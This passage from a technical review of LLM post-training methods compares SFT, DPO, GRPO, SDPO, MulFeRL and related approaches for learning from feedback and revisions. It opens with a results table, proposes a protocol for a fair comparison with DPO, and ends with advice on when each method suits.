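| None | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| SFT including critique-refined answers | 33.6 | 53.1 |
| SDPO | 38.8 | 61.5 |
| RLTF-FM | 39.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 61.2 |
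| MulFeRL | 46.3 | 68.4 |

SFT was well behind, and SDPO's advantage over GRPO had disappeared. Li and colleagues were comparing other methods with their own, so they had less reason to tune the others carefully. Even so, the table is a reason not to expect the gains in the original papers to carry over to a new set-up.

MulFeRL uses feedback only when every answer in a group fails. If the next group is partly right, it uses GRPO. If the whole group is right, GRPO has no failures to compare the answers with, so MulFeRL applies a DPO-like loss that prefers the new answers to the failed ones. Removing that loss lowered the 7B model's score from 78.7% to 76.1% on MATH-500 and from 24.0% to 19.7% on AIME 2024. This suggests that contrasting failures with corrections can help reinforcement learning. The pairs differ from ordinary revision pairs, however, because the method matches failures and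 successes at random and includes the feedback in the context when it scores the successes. MulFeRL also takes more compute than the other reinforcement learning methods.

### A fair comparison with DPO

Several experiments have compared SFT and DPO on the same revisions, with mixed results. There is less evidence on the other methods. ReAlign's ablation compares two prompt formats but never uses the first attempt as the rejected answer. SRPO's comparisons with DPO used ordinary preference pairs. The main experiments on RLTF, SDPO and SD-Zero used GRPO and forms of SFT as baselines, so they don't show how DPO would have done with the same revisions.

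A fair test could work like this:

1. Start every method from the same model and prompts. Collect the first attempts, feedback and revisions once, check them, and give every method the same records.
2. Compare SFT, DPO, the two together, and DPO with the first attempt in the prompt. For that last method, keep a second, worse revision of each attempt.
3. Test SDPO and similar methods separately, because they need fresh attempts throughout training. In that comparison, DPO should also get new first attempts and revisions every round. Otherwise, the test can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of fresher data.
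4. Include a control without revisions, which spends the same compute on sampling more answers and runs SFT on those that pass. In the SD-Zero experiments, this simple method beat GRPO on average with both models.
5. Give each method the same total compute, counting feedback, revisions, any training of the reviser, and the search for settings. SFT's cheaper steps then allow it more passes through the data.
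6. Score first attempts on new prompts, without feedback and at the temperature users will get. Use a checker, or a judge that had no part in making the data, and record answer length and performance on unrelated tasks.
7. Repeat each run with at least three random seeds. With 2,000 test prompts, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so smaller differences mean little.

### When to use each method

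SFT on the revisions is the natural choice when they are finished answers much better than the model's current output, and when compute is limited. It also suits a model that rarely produces anything close to the revision, as with the English-to-Russian translations.

DPO is more attractive when the revisions are small, checked corrections, or when each fixes only some of an answer's faults. It works from stored data, so nobody has to run a checker or a critic during training. A small SFT term is worth including in the hyperparameter search, because DPO and SFT together have often beaten either loss alone.

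Training with the first attempt in the prompt makes most sense if the deployed model will revise its answers. Users then have to wait for a second answer, and someone has to confirm that it is better than the first.

Distillation from feedback needs a model that can use feedback well and enough compute to sample new answers throughout training. Coding is a good fit because error messages are easy to get and usually point to the fault without revealing the answer. If the only feedback is pass or fail, the model first needs to learn to revise, as in SD-Zero. If the model already solves a fair share of the problems within several samples, GRPO or SFT on the correct samples should come first, because neither needs revisions.
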